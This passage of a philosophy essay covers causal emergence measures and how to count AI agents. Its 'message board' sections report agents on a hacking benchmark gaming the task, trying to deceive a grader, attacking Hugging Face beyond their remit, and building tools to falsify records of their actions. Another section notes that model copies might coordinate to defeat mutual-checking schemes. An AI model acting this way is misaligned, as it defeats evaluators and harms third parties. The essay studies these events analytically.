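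Kim could answer that the exact pattern was still enough on that occasion. Both claims can be true, because a pattern can be enough to produce an effect even if many of its details made no difference. Potter and Mitchell also argue that quantum randomness allows for causes at higher levels. This argument is weaker, because the parts still determine the probabilities, and the whole doesn't cause a random event.

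### A cat, three rooms and a shed

In 2013 Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a way to measure and compare causes at different levels of a system. They use the term "causal emergence" for cases where a coarse description of the system has stronger causal relationships than a detailed one.

Their measure is effective information, which Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, explains as follows. We put the system into each of its possible states equally often and see what state comes next. If C is the state we chose and E is the state that follows, then

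EI = H(E) − H(E | C).

This is the mutual information between cause and effect, but we set the starting states ourselves instead of waiting for them to occur.

Suppose a cat lives in a house with a kitchen, a lounge and a bedroom. Every hour it goes to one of the three rooms at random, possibly the one it is already in. If it is in the garden shed, it stays there because the door is shut. This gives four states: the three rooms, which lead to one another at random, and the shed, which leads only to itself.

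If we don't know where someone put the cat, all four places are equally likely an hour later, so our uncertainty is 2 bits. If we know it started in the shed, no uncertainty remains. If it started in a room, three places are equally likely, which leaves log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Three of the four starting places are rooms, so on average 1.19 bits remain. The effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

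Now suppose we record only whether the cat is in the house or the shed, and put it in each equally often. Our uncertainty about where the cat will be is 1 bit, and knowing where it started removes all that uncertainty. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, which is more than before, although the description is simpler.

Most simplifications don't help. If we put the kitchen and lounge in one group and the bedroom and shed in the other, the effective information falls to 0.08 bits. But if the house had seven rooms instead of three, the detailed description would have only 0.54 bits, while "house or shed" would still have 1 bit. As the number of rooms grows, the effective information of the detailed description approaches zero.

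### Noise and redundancy

Hoel shows that the effective information of a system with *n* states is

EI = log₂ *n* × (determinism − degeneracy).

Determinism is 1 if every state has only one possible next state, and 0 if every state could lead to any state with equal probability. Degeneracy measures how far different states lead to the same result. The cat that wanders at random has low determinism and no degeneracy.

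A second cat shows how redundancy works. It always goes to the kitchen from any room in the house, but stays in the shed if someone puts it there. We can always predict where it will go next, but when we find it in the kitchen, we can't tell which room it came from.

| Cat and description | Determinism | Degeneracy | Effective information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering cat, four places | 0.41 | 0 | 0.81 |
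| Kitchen-loving cat, four places | 1 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Either cat, house or shed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Grouping the rooms halves log₂ *n*, from 2 to 1, but it also removes the noise or redundancy, which more than makes up for the loss.

Hoel compares this to sending messages. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, showed that a suitable code can make communication reliable over a noisy line without changing the line. If a line scrambles three of its four signals among themselves, the sender does best to treat those three as one signal and use it half the time. Hoel regards a coarse description as a code that uses only the differences that survive the noise. He thinks it can therefore carry more information than the detailed description, whereas a mere summary could at best carry as much.

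### Can agents be seen at the level of atoms?

Hoel applied the idea to agents in a 2018 essay, *Agent Above, Atom Below*. He argues that agents causally emerge from their physics, so someone who describes only a person's atoms misses causal relationships that exist at the coarser level. On this view, goals and intentions are more than a convenient fiction, even though they don't appear in a description of the atoms. In Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), he called causal emergence a way of claiming that "your agent description is really real".

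Hoel gives two reasons why agents in particular should be invisible at the level of atoms. First, agents maintain themselves. A causal relationship between a person's intention and a later action lasts, while one between particular atoms may disappear almost immediately. Second, some of an agent's causal relationships run through its surroundings. A thirsty person's brain moves a hand, the hand lifts a glass, and the drink changes the brain. In an online discussion of the essay, he said that examining the brain alone would not reveal such relationships.

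The second reason supports a wider description more than a coarser one, because someone who tracked every atom in the person, the glass and the water would capture the whole loop. The first reason is better, but Hoel's conclusion that describing an agent in terms of atoms "will always be a failure of causal model fitting" goes beyond his evidence. His calculations concern systems with a handful of states, and nobody has calculated the effective information of a person's atoms.

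### Is the gain only a matter of weights?

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that the extra information comes from comparing two different experiments. When we put the cat in each of the four places equally often, it starts in the house three quarters of the time, but when we choose equally between house and shed, it starts in the house half the time.

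If we use the first set of weights for both descriptions, both give 0.81 bits. If we use the second set, and choose equally among the three rooms whenever we choose the house, both give 1 bit. With matching weights, the detailed description can never do worse, because anyone who knows which room the cat is in also knows that it is in the house. Aaronson accepts that there are higher-level causes, such as an itch that made him scratch his nose, but he sees no conflict between that and a complete physical account of the nose.

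Hoel replies that we should design an experiment for the level we are studying. To find out whether a switch controls a lamp, we compare "up" with "down" without weighting them by the number of atoms in each. This is how people do experiments, which is a good reason to care about the second set of weights. But a detailed description of the same experiment gives just as many bits.

Eberhardt and Lee (2022) add in *Causal Emergence* that a system may never receive inputs with the weights Hoel chooses. If the cat is almost always in the house, the system could transmit the full bit but doesn't. They conclude that Hoel's theory describes potential rather than actual emergence.

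They also object that the method can group states with different effects. Their example is total cholesterol, which combines two kinds that may affect the heart in opposite ways. The effect of raising the total then depends on which kind rises, so "raise total cholesterol" isn't a definite intervention. Hoel's method makes it definite by averaging over all the ways to do it with equal weights, but equal weighting seems arbitrary. In another of their examples, the method groups two of three states if we look one step ahead but none if we look two steps ahead, and a good coarse description shouldn't depend so heavily on how far ahead we look.

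### The second version

Hoel's 2025 theory drops effective information as its measure and starts from two older ideas about causes. A cause is sufficient if it guarantees its effect, and necessary if the effect wouldn't happen without it. Being in the kitchen now is neither sufficient nor necessary for the wandering cat to be there in an hour, since it gives the cat only a one-in-three chance and the cat could also arrive from another room. But being in the house now is both sufficient and necessary for being in the house an hour later.

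Determinism generalizes sufficiency, and specificity, which is 1 minus degeneracy, generalizes necessity. The score for a description is

CP = determinism + specificity − 1,

where CP stands for "causal primitives". This equals determinism minus degeneracy, so it is the old formula without the factor for size. The wandering cat scores 0.41 when we track all four places and 1 when we record only house or shed.

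The second version, which removes the size factor, detects emergence in some cases where the first does not. Suppose a house and a barn have two rooms each, and a cat wanders between the rooms of whichever building it is in but never crosses to the other. The effective information is 1 bit whether we track rooms or buildings, so the first version detects no emergence. Under the second version, the score rises from 0.5 for rooms to 1 for buildings.

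The second version also keeps the scales in between. We can merge the first cat's four places one step at a time, first combining the kitchen and lounge and then adding the bedroom. The score goes from 0.41 to 0.58 to 1. Hoel credits the detailed description with 0.41, the intermediate one with the 0.17 it adds, and the coarsest with the remaining 0.42, so the coarse description adds to the detailed one instead of replacing it.

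Hoel says that this kind of emergence no longer depends on using equal weights at each level, and that is true in the cat's case. If the cat starts in the house three quarters of the time under both descriptions, the score still rises from 0.41 to 0.81. But this doesn't fully answer Aaronson, because both descriptions still provide 0.81 bits about what comes next. The score rises because 0.81 is a larger share of the 1 bit that two states can carry than of the 2 bits that four can carry. So the coarse description is more efficient, but it contains no information that the detailed one lacks.

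For the same reason, causal emergence is weak emergence. Hoel accepts that the coarse states reduce to the detailed ones and claims only that the gain in the score does not reduce. A system with no noise and no redundancy at its most detailed level would show no gain, and the universe as a whole might be such a system. Hoel replies that in a model of the entire universe, nobody is outside the system to intervene, so the notion of a cause no longer applies.

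### Top-heavy and bottom-heavy systems

A system with eight states has 4,140 possible groupings, including the one that keeps every state separate. The 2025 theory follows a single path through these groupings, from fine to coarse. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extend the theory to all of them. They compare each grouping with every finer grouping that can be merged to form it, and count only what it adds beyond the best of those.

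There are 15 ways to group the cat's four places, and only five get any credit. Tracking all four places gets 0.41, each of the three groupings that merge two rooms gets 0.17, and "house or shed" gets 0.42. These add up to 1.35, although no description can score more than 1. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that the credits generally don't add up to the maximum score, so we shouldn't read them as shares of a fixed amount of causation.

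A system is top-heavy if most of the credit goes to coarse groupings and bottom-heavy if most goes to fine ones. In other systems, the credit peaks in the middle or is spread widely. One example has a starting state, two states that alternate and two end states. Five of the 52 ways to group these states contribute, and the largest contribution comes from grouping them into start, cycle and end, as we would probably do ourselves.

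They also grew networks of 40 states, in which each new state tended to link to states that already had many links. When this preference was weak, the systems were bottom-heavy. When it was strong, nearly everything led to a few hubs, and the systems were top-heavy. In between, near the point where networks become "scale-free" in the usual sense of having a few very well-connected members, the credit was spread most evenly across levels and most unevenly within them. Jansma and Hoel call such systems literally scale-free, because no single scale dominates. (This isn't Kulveit's sense of the word.)

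The last part of the study describes systems designed to have exactly one emergent scale. Their basic component is a ring of states in which the system stays where it is with probability 0.2 and otherwise moves to the next state. Merging all the states in a ring removes the uncertainty, while merging only some of them gains nothing. Only one of 877 groupings in these systems contributed anything beyond the detailed description.

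These are small systems whose probabilities Jansma and Hoel knew exactly. In *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues describe finding good scales in real data as one of the field's two main tasks, and it is hard because there are so many possible groupings. Jansma and Hoel also dropped a safeguard from the earlier 2025 paper, which rejected any coarse description that didn't match the detailed one's behavior over the next five steps. That safeguard would exclude cases like total cholesterol. Jansma and Hoel report that checking for this match made no significant difference, but they don't show the data.

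### One real scale or several?

The first version of the theory picked out the scale with the most effective information. In 2013 Hoel and his coauthors argued that this scale supersedes the more detailed one. This reverses Kim's argument by leaving the parts, rather than the whole, with nothing to do, which is no easier to believe. By 2016 Hoel preferred a layered view in which each level contributes something, and the second version of the theory makes this explicit.

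Eberhardt and Lee give another reason to allow several scales. Economists, biologists and chemists all find causes in the same people, and a theory that selects one scale can't explain how they all can. Eberhardt and Lee suggest that the right level of detail for a cause depends on the effect we want to explain. We may need every detail of a kick to predict exactly where a football will cross the goal line, but a goalkeeper who only has to dive left or right needs far less. This follows the philosopher Stephen Yablo's idea that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with enough detail to account for it and no more.

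The same is true of the bicycle firm. The firm's price cut explains why a rival also cut its prices, because the rival would have responded in the same way whichever department had pushed for the cut. To explain why the accountant had to reopen the budget, we need to know what sales and finance did. Neither level is the real one for every purpose, but some levels are better than others, since most ways of grouping the firm's staff, such as by birthday, would explain neither event.

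This also weakens the exclusion argument. Its third premise is plausible for two bullets, either of which could have hit without the other. But the firm's price cut consisted of things its staff did, so the price cut and the staff's actions were not separate, competing causes. Kim would say that the firm then adds nothing of its own, which is right if he means that it adds no new force. But someone who knew only what each person did would still have to work out which of those details made a difference to the rival.

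A cell, a body and a colony can therefore all be causes, and we don't have to choose among them. Krakauer and colleagues' measures also allowed nested individuals. But causal emergence doesn't replace those measures, because it groups the states of a system that we have already picked out. "House or shed" gets a perfect score, but we can't use that score to decide whether the individual is the cat, the cat with its fleas, or the whole property. When a reader asked Hoel about Krakauer's approach, he said it sounded useful for defining the boundaries of systems.

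### Causes that aren't agents

A room's temperature causes a thermostat's reading, and the exact motion of each air molecule makes almost no difference. Temperature is therefore a good example of a higher-level cause, but it has no goals. Hoel agrees that causal emergence can occur without purposeful behavior, but he thinks purposeful behavior requires causal emergence.

Potter and Mitchell treat higher-level causation as only one of eight conditions for an agent to cause its own actions. The agent must also have a boundary, persist, and be active without outside prompting. Its parts must work together closely, its past must have shaped how it responds, and things must be able to go well or badly for it. There must also be randomness at the lowest level. All eight conditions come in degrees, and Potter and Mitchell think living things meet at least some of them.

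The condition that parts work together addresses a problem that Kim's argument doesn't cover. Even if a whole is a genuine cause at its own level, one part may have been solely responsible for what the whole did. If the bicycle firm's owner sets every price alone, "the firm cut its prices" still explains what the rival did, but one person made the decision. Pollution in the countries governed by a random dictator has the same kind of explanation. Potter and Mitchell contrast such cases with a bacterium swimming toward food. Biologists have traced a pathway from the receptors that detect food to the tails that drive the cell, but the cell's metabolism constantly alters how that pathway responds, so it would be misleading to say that the pathway alone moves the bacterium.

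It also matters whether the system or an observer does the grouping. We group the cat's three rooms, and nothing in the house depends on that grouping. A nerve cell groups its own inputs, since it responds the same way to many different patterns of signals. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, make this difference central to agency. They look for a loop in which a system's own coarse-graining helps to generate its behavior, rather than a pattern that only an observer picks out. A thermostat partly fits this description, because it ignores individual molecules and its response changes the temperature it measures. But they also describe agency as regulation toward goals that the system generates itself, and a thermostat's target comes from its user.

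Another proposal is that a whole is more of an agent than its parts if it can give up something now for a larger gain later. According to *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (2023), this ability belongs to the whole if it comes from how experience has changed the relationships among the parts, and not from the parts themselves or from a designer. We could check whether the bicycle firm still accepts a bad quarter to win customers after new managers take over. If it does, and nobody wrote the policy down for them, the ability probably lies in how the departments have learned to work together.

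## What counts as one agent among AI systems?

The bicycle firm's managers are easy to count because each has one body, one memory and one character. AI systems are harder to count because the same model can have many memories and characters at once. A company trains a language model once, which fixes a long list of numbers called its weights, and then runs the model in many conversations at the same time. Each conversation has its own memory, and hidden instructions, called a system prompt, can give the model a different character in each.

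Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* compares the question of what counts as one AI agent to the same question about Pando, a grove of about 47,000 aspen trees in Utah. The trees are genetically identical and grow from one root system, so we could call the grove a single organism. But if someone cuts down one tree, the others stay standing. It is also unclear whether a clone planted elsewhere would still be part of Pando, or whether a branch from a different aspen would become part of it once grafted on. Kulveit thinks that our intuitions about individuals are based on humans, and that individuality in AI systems is often more like individuality in plants.

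### Counting the agents in one job

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an assistant based on Claude fix a slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself. Some of the copies consult a service built on OpenAI's GPT models, while a group of small, cheap agents based on the Chinese model Qwen surveys nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents tell the householder that the house has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. Identifying the AI responsible requires deciding how many AIs were involved.

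Suppose there were three Qwens and one GPT conversation alongside the Claudes. Four of the Claudes had instructions to think like a burglar, while every other system kept the character of a helpful assistant. One program on the householder's phone directed the Claudes and Qwens, and the GPT service ran its own program.

| What counts as one agent | The agents | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A set of trained weights | Claude, GPT, Qwen | 3 |
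| A running conversation | 18 Claudes, 1 GPT, 3 Qwens | 22 |
| A persona played by one model | Claude as assistant, Claude as burglar, GPT as assistant, Qwen as assistant | 4 |
| A persona, whichever model plays it | assistant, burglar | 2 |
| A program directing model calls | the phone's, the service's | 2 |
| A team of copies | the Claudes, the Qwens, and GPT alone | 3 |
| Everything working on the connection | the whole group | 1 |

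Counting sets of weights and counting teams of copies give the same number here, but only because there is one household. If a neighbor ran the same job at the same time, there would be six teams but still three sets of weights. *The Pando Problem* adds larger candidates, such as a family of models that keeps its name and character across versions, or even all of today's AI systems together.

Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs two kinds of identity for AI systems. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human who can be held responsible for it, which may only require knowing whose phone ran the program. "Thick" identity picks out units with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the AI that misbehaved and gives it a reason to stop. None of the rows in the table reliably identifies such units, since the 18 Claudes might share a goal or work against one another.

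As a solution, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AI systems, that would hold money and computing time in its own name. The systems in charge would have an incentive to share control only with systems that had the same goals, because companies that shared it carelessly would lose their resources and disappear. They expect each surviving company to become a coherent agent. The process resembles selection between groups of yeast, but nobody has tested the prediction. The proposal also assumes some of the coherence it is meant to produce, because an AI system can choose partners that share its goals only if those goals are already fairly stable.

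### Weights, conversations and personas

Philosophers have mostly asked which of these candidates could have beliefs and desires. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews their answers. David Chalmers rejects the weights because they are an abstract object, don't change during a conversation and produce very different behavior from one conversation to another. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a data center in New York may process one step of a conversation and another in Texas the next, while a single chip serves many conversations at once. This leaves the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever hardware it uses. Companies sometimes switch models partway through a conversation, so Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, which continues through the switch.

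Jonathan Birch denies that anything lasts through a conversation with a language model the way a person lasts through a day. The model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, and he argues that only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one step with the next.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more carries over. At each step the model stores internal results that later steps use. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model, the step after the first hundred pieces of text draws on 64,000 of these results. Some of them carry something like an intention. When researchers asked Claude to follow a line of verse ending in "grab it", a representation of the word "rabbit" was active before the second line began and steered the line toward that word. If a different model took over after the line's first two words, it would receive those words but not the plan, and might end the line with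 "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation that switches models contains two minds in succession, so they prefer virtual instances to threads.

The stored plan is good evidence that a conversation has an inner continuity that the transcript doesn't show, but weaker evidence against Birch. When a conversation moves to another server, the company usually discards the stored results, and the same model rebuilds them almost exactly from the transcript. So the transcript and the weights, which Birch thought too weak a link, are enough to recover the plan.

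An agent's character can also change within a single conversation. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes long-running agents that seemed to resume a conversation normally but had lost the persona their operators gave them and identified themselves as Claude, an AI assistant. The persona depended on the system prompt, which doesn't appear in the visible transcript, so a user could scroll back through an unbroken conversation without learning that the character had changed.

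Perhaps, then, we should count characters. One worry is that a model can play any number of them, but personas seem to have a fairly simple internal structure. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study in which researchers had three models play 275 characters, from analyst to ghost, and averaged the model's internal activity for each. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among the characters. In the other two, it took 8 and 19, out of the thousands available. In another study, researchers found an internal signal for how much a model likes a task. With the model's usual persona, the signal was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but with an "evil" persona it was strong for phishing.

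If the same weights have opposite preferences under different personas, the preferences seem to belong to the persona. Beckmann and Butlin therefore add two candidates: a persona within one conversation and a persona across all of a model's conversations. They keep the virtual instance as a third candidate and don't choose among the three. Dennett's standard may not require a choice. Knowing the persona is most useful for predicting whether the next reply will help with a phishing email, but we need to know the conversation to predict which of the householder's passwords the reply will contain.

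Shared reward in training is another way to group AI systems. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* describes how two GPT conversations might each work on half of a mathematics problem and receive a reward only if the combined answer is right. Claude and GPT could also take turns in one conversation and receive a common reward. Both pairs are trained as one player, although the first pair has separate conversations and the second has separate weights. Since rewards shape what a system tends to pursue, shared reward may be a better guide to shared goals than shared weights are.

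### New abilities and new goals

In the last row of the table, the whole group counts as one agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "emergent agency" for cases where harmless systems or behaviors combine to produce qualitatively different capabilities or goals. It lists emergent capabilities and emergent goals separately, and a group can have one without the other.

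Suppose one agent can find passwords but has no network access, and another has access but can't find passwords. Together they can break into a computer, which neither could do alone, but this doesn't mean the pair is trying to. An emergent goal is one that the group pursues although no member does. The simulated world of five polluting countries behaved like an agent with such a goal.

A group can also share a goal because someone gave every member the same one. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a reason to count the group as one unit. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that write software together have different jobs but no objectives of their own, so the whole team is the smallest unit that acts independently. Traders in a market are separate units, even if they all want profit, because each would pursue its own profit at the market's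 expense. Jørgensen and colleagues allow that a market may be a collective agent. The two views are compatible because Lee, Bu and colleagues count independent interests, while Jørgensen and colleagues ask whether a description of the whole predicts what it does.

### Three agents push a box

In *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train three simulated agents that shared a goal from the start, which was to push a box past obstacles to a target. No agent was assigned to lead. To find out whether leaders emerged anyway, the researchers calculated how much each agent's action would change if another agent's state changed slightly. If moving the first agent a little greatly changes how the second pushes, but moving the second hardly affects the first, then the second depends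 on the first. The researchers added up these dependencies to rank the agents.

A hierarchy formed, and it changed as the team went from pushing in a straight line to avoiding an obstacle or turning the box. Agents well positioned for the current phase tended to rank highest. The random starting values of the agents' networks also affected whether one agent led throughout or different agents led at different times.

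The hierarchy emerged, but the training supplied the goal. A high-ranking agent in this hierarchy is one that the others respond to, which could be because it directs them or because it is in their way. Chen and colleagues show that a team with one goal can divide into roles without instructions. This is some evidence against treating a visible leader as proof that the leader's goal is the group's goal.

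### The message board

A much larger group formed by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Perhaps 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some found they could leave messages for one another in folder names in a shared software store. The first message on what became the main board was a request for help with an impossible task.

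*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. The three researchers, from the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

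Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate any flag without breaking into anything. They believed, wrongly, that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them for this, so they looked for a way to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the grader worked. When the researchers had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, it found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Another agent had assigned the work to 25 of them, and 21 wanted to help their peers. (An agent could have several motives, and the researchers didn't check the classifications in detail.)

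So the agents shared a goal, but mostly one that each already had. They also had conventions that no human had given them. An agent could write HOLD to stop others from interfering with something, or VETO to block a proposal. When one agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first dropped it. The system worked less well when another agent announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead.

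The group also had new abilities. Its members built tools to falsify the record of their own actions, and the researchers judged that even a very long-lived single agent of similar skill probably couldn't have matched some of the group's achievements.

Some agents took risks for the others, which is the hardest behavior to explain by each agent's own goal. To test whether a doctored target would load in place of the real one, an agent had to shut down its own target, and if the experiment failed, the agent would almost certainly fail its task. Some agents tried to recruit volunteers with little time left. When one volunteer tried to delay, another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result would save hundreds. The volunteer had written in its reasoning, "We should obey collective", and it seems to have gone through with the experiment in the end.

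This is close to the test suggested for the crowd at the embassy, where some rioters would give up their own chance of getting in so that others could. If each agent cared only about its own score, we would expect fewer volunteers. But the sacrifice was often small, because many volunteers had already seen a flag they believed would disqualify them. One that still had a large budget reasoned that its own prospects were perhaps "already near zero". The agent that first proposed rigging a submission to send back information about the grader removed the rigging from its own submission, because keeping it might have meant losing its score.

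Grinbaum (2026) interprets the same report philosophically in *The Hermon Moment*. He distinguishes the message board, where text is stored, from "the Board", the social order that formed there. No one designed the Board, but it had distinct roles, outlasted individual members, and gave agents reasons to act. He calls this self-transcendence, meaning that the members produce an order together and then treat it as a constraint from outside. The title refers to an ancient Jewish story in which two hundred angels bind themselves by an oath on Mount Hermon. The records contain no such oath, and Grinbaum argues that people invent a founding moment and a single protagonist to make sense of thousands of small exchanges. The press, for example, was writing about a "hive mind" within days.

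Grinbaum places the Board below a corporate agent and above a statistical aggregate, which seems about right. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes the philosopher Peter French's argument that a corporation can have intentions because its organization chart and rules turn what individuals do into a corporate decision. The Board had coordinators and rules, but it had no procedure for settling what it had decided as a whole, and its most active coordinator wasn't the main organizer of the attack.

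Wijk and colleagues had far more text than three people could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The researchers warn that the model's analysis often reflected the point of view of the agents in the text and may have exaggerated how well they coordinated.

### Habits that spread

Agents can come to behave alike without sharing a goal. Lee, Bu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models that interacted only in small local encounters settled on a common convention. The populations also developed strong biases that their members didn't have individually. Such a bias is a property of the group, but it doesn't imply a shared goal, just as people who all drive on the left aren't pursuing anything together.

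Cheating may spread in a similar way. Lee, Bu and colleagues also cite a study in which agents tended to revise their choices when they were unsure and their peers seemed very confident. Wijk and colleagues quote an agent on the message board that recognized the attack was outside its task but decided to continue because the task was impossible and, in its words, "peers doing it". Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began to spread, more than 90% quickly joined in.

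Contagion could explain part of this, but most of these agents also had their own reason to join, which was to learn about the grader. An experiment could separate the two by comparing agents that had seen a teammate cheat with agents that hadn't. If the first group cheated more, that would be evidence of contagion but not of a common goal, because each agent could copy its neighbor and care only about its own score. To show a common goal, an experiment would have to find agents cheating in ways that helped the group but not themselves, for example by covering for one another.

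### Many agents with the same training

A skeptic could accept all these results and still deny that any new agent appeared. About 95% of the agents on the message board ran on one OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest on another. They had similar tasks and met the same obstacle, so we should expect them to do similar things, just as Searle's picnickers all ran to the shelter when it rained. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments so readily. The models had learned even words such as "veto" and "owner" from human writing.

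The history of one convention supports both sides. Two agents, apparently without knowing of each other, thought of creating a folder as a personal mailbox. The skeptic would predict this, since similar systems often solve the same problem the same way. But a third agent looked at an existing mailbox, noted that it was a new convention and copied it. Similar training alone doesn't explain that step, which also depended on the messages. Researchers could separate the effects of training and messages by giving copies of the agents the same technical information without any contact, and seeing how many still took risks for the others.

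Kulveit draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar training. If two copies of a model each expect the other to reason the same way, they may coordinate without exchanging a message. He compares this to holding a toothpick in each hand and making your hands fence. A real fight is hard because whatever controls one hand knows too much about the other. Such coordination would be a problem for safety schemes that rely on AI systems to check one another, since these schemes assume that the systems are separate players. *The Pando Problem* offers the argument as an intuition and doesn't test it.

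Similar training also doesn't settle whether a group is one agent. An animal's cells are nearly identical genetically, and that is no reason to deny that they form an animal. Queller and Strassmann would judge the group by how much its parts cooperate and how little they conflict. The agents on the board cooperated a great deal, but they also ignored one another's HOLDs, and at least one suspected that others were posting under false names. By the fifth day, some had begun to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could tell who wrote them.
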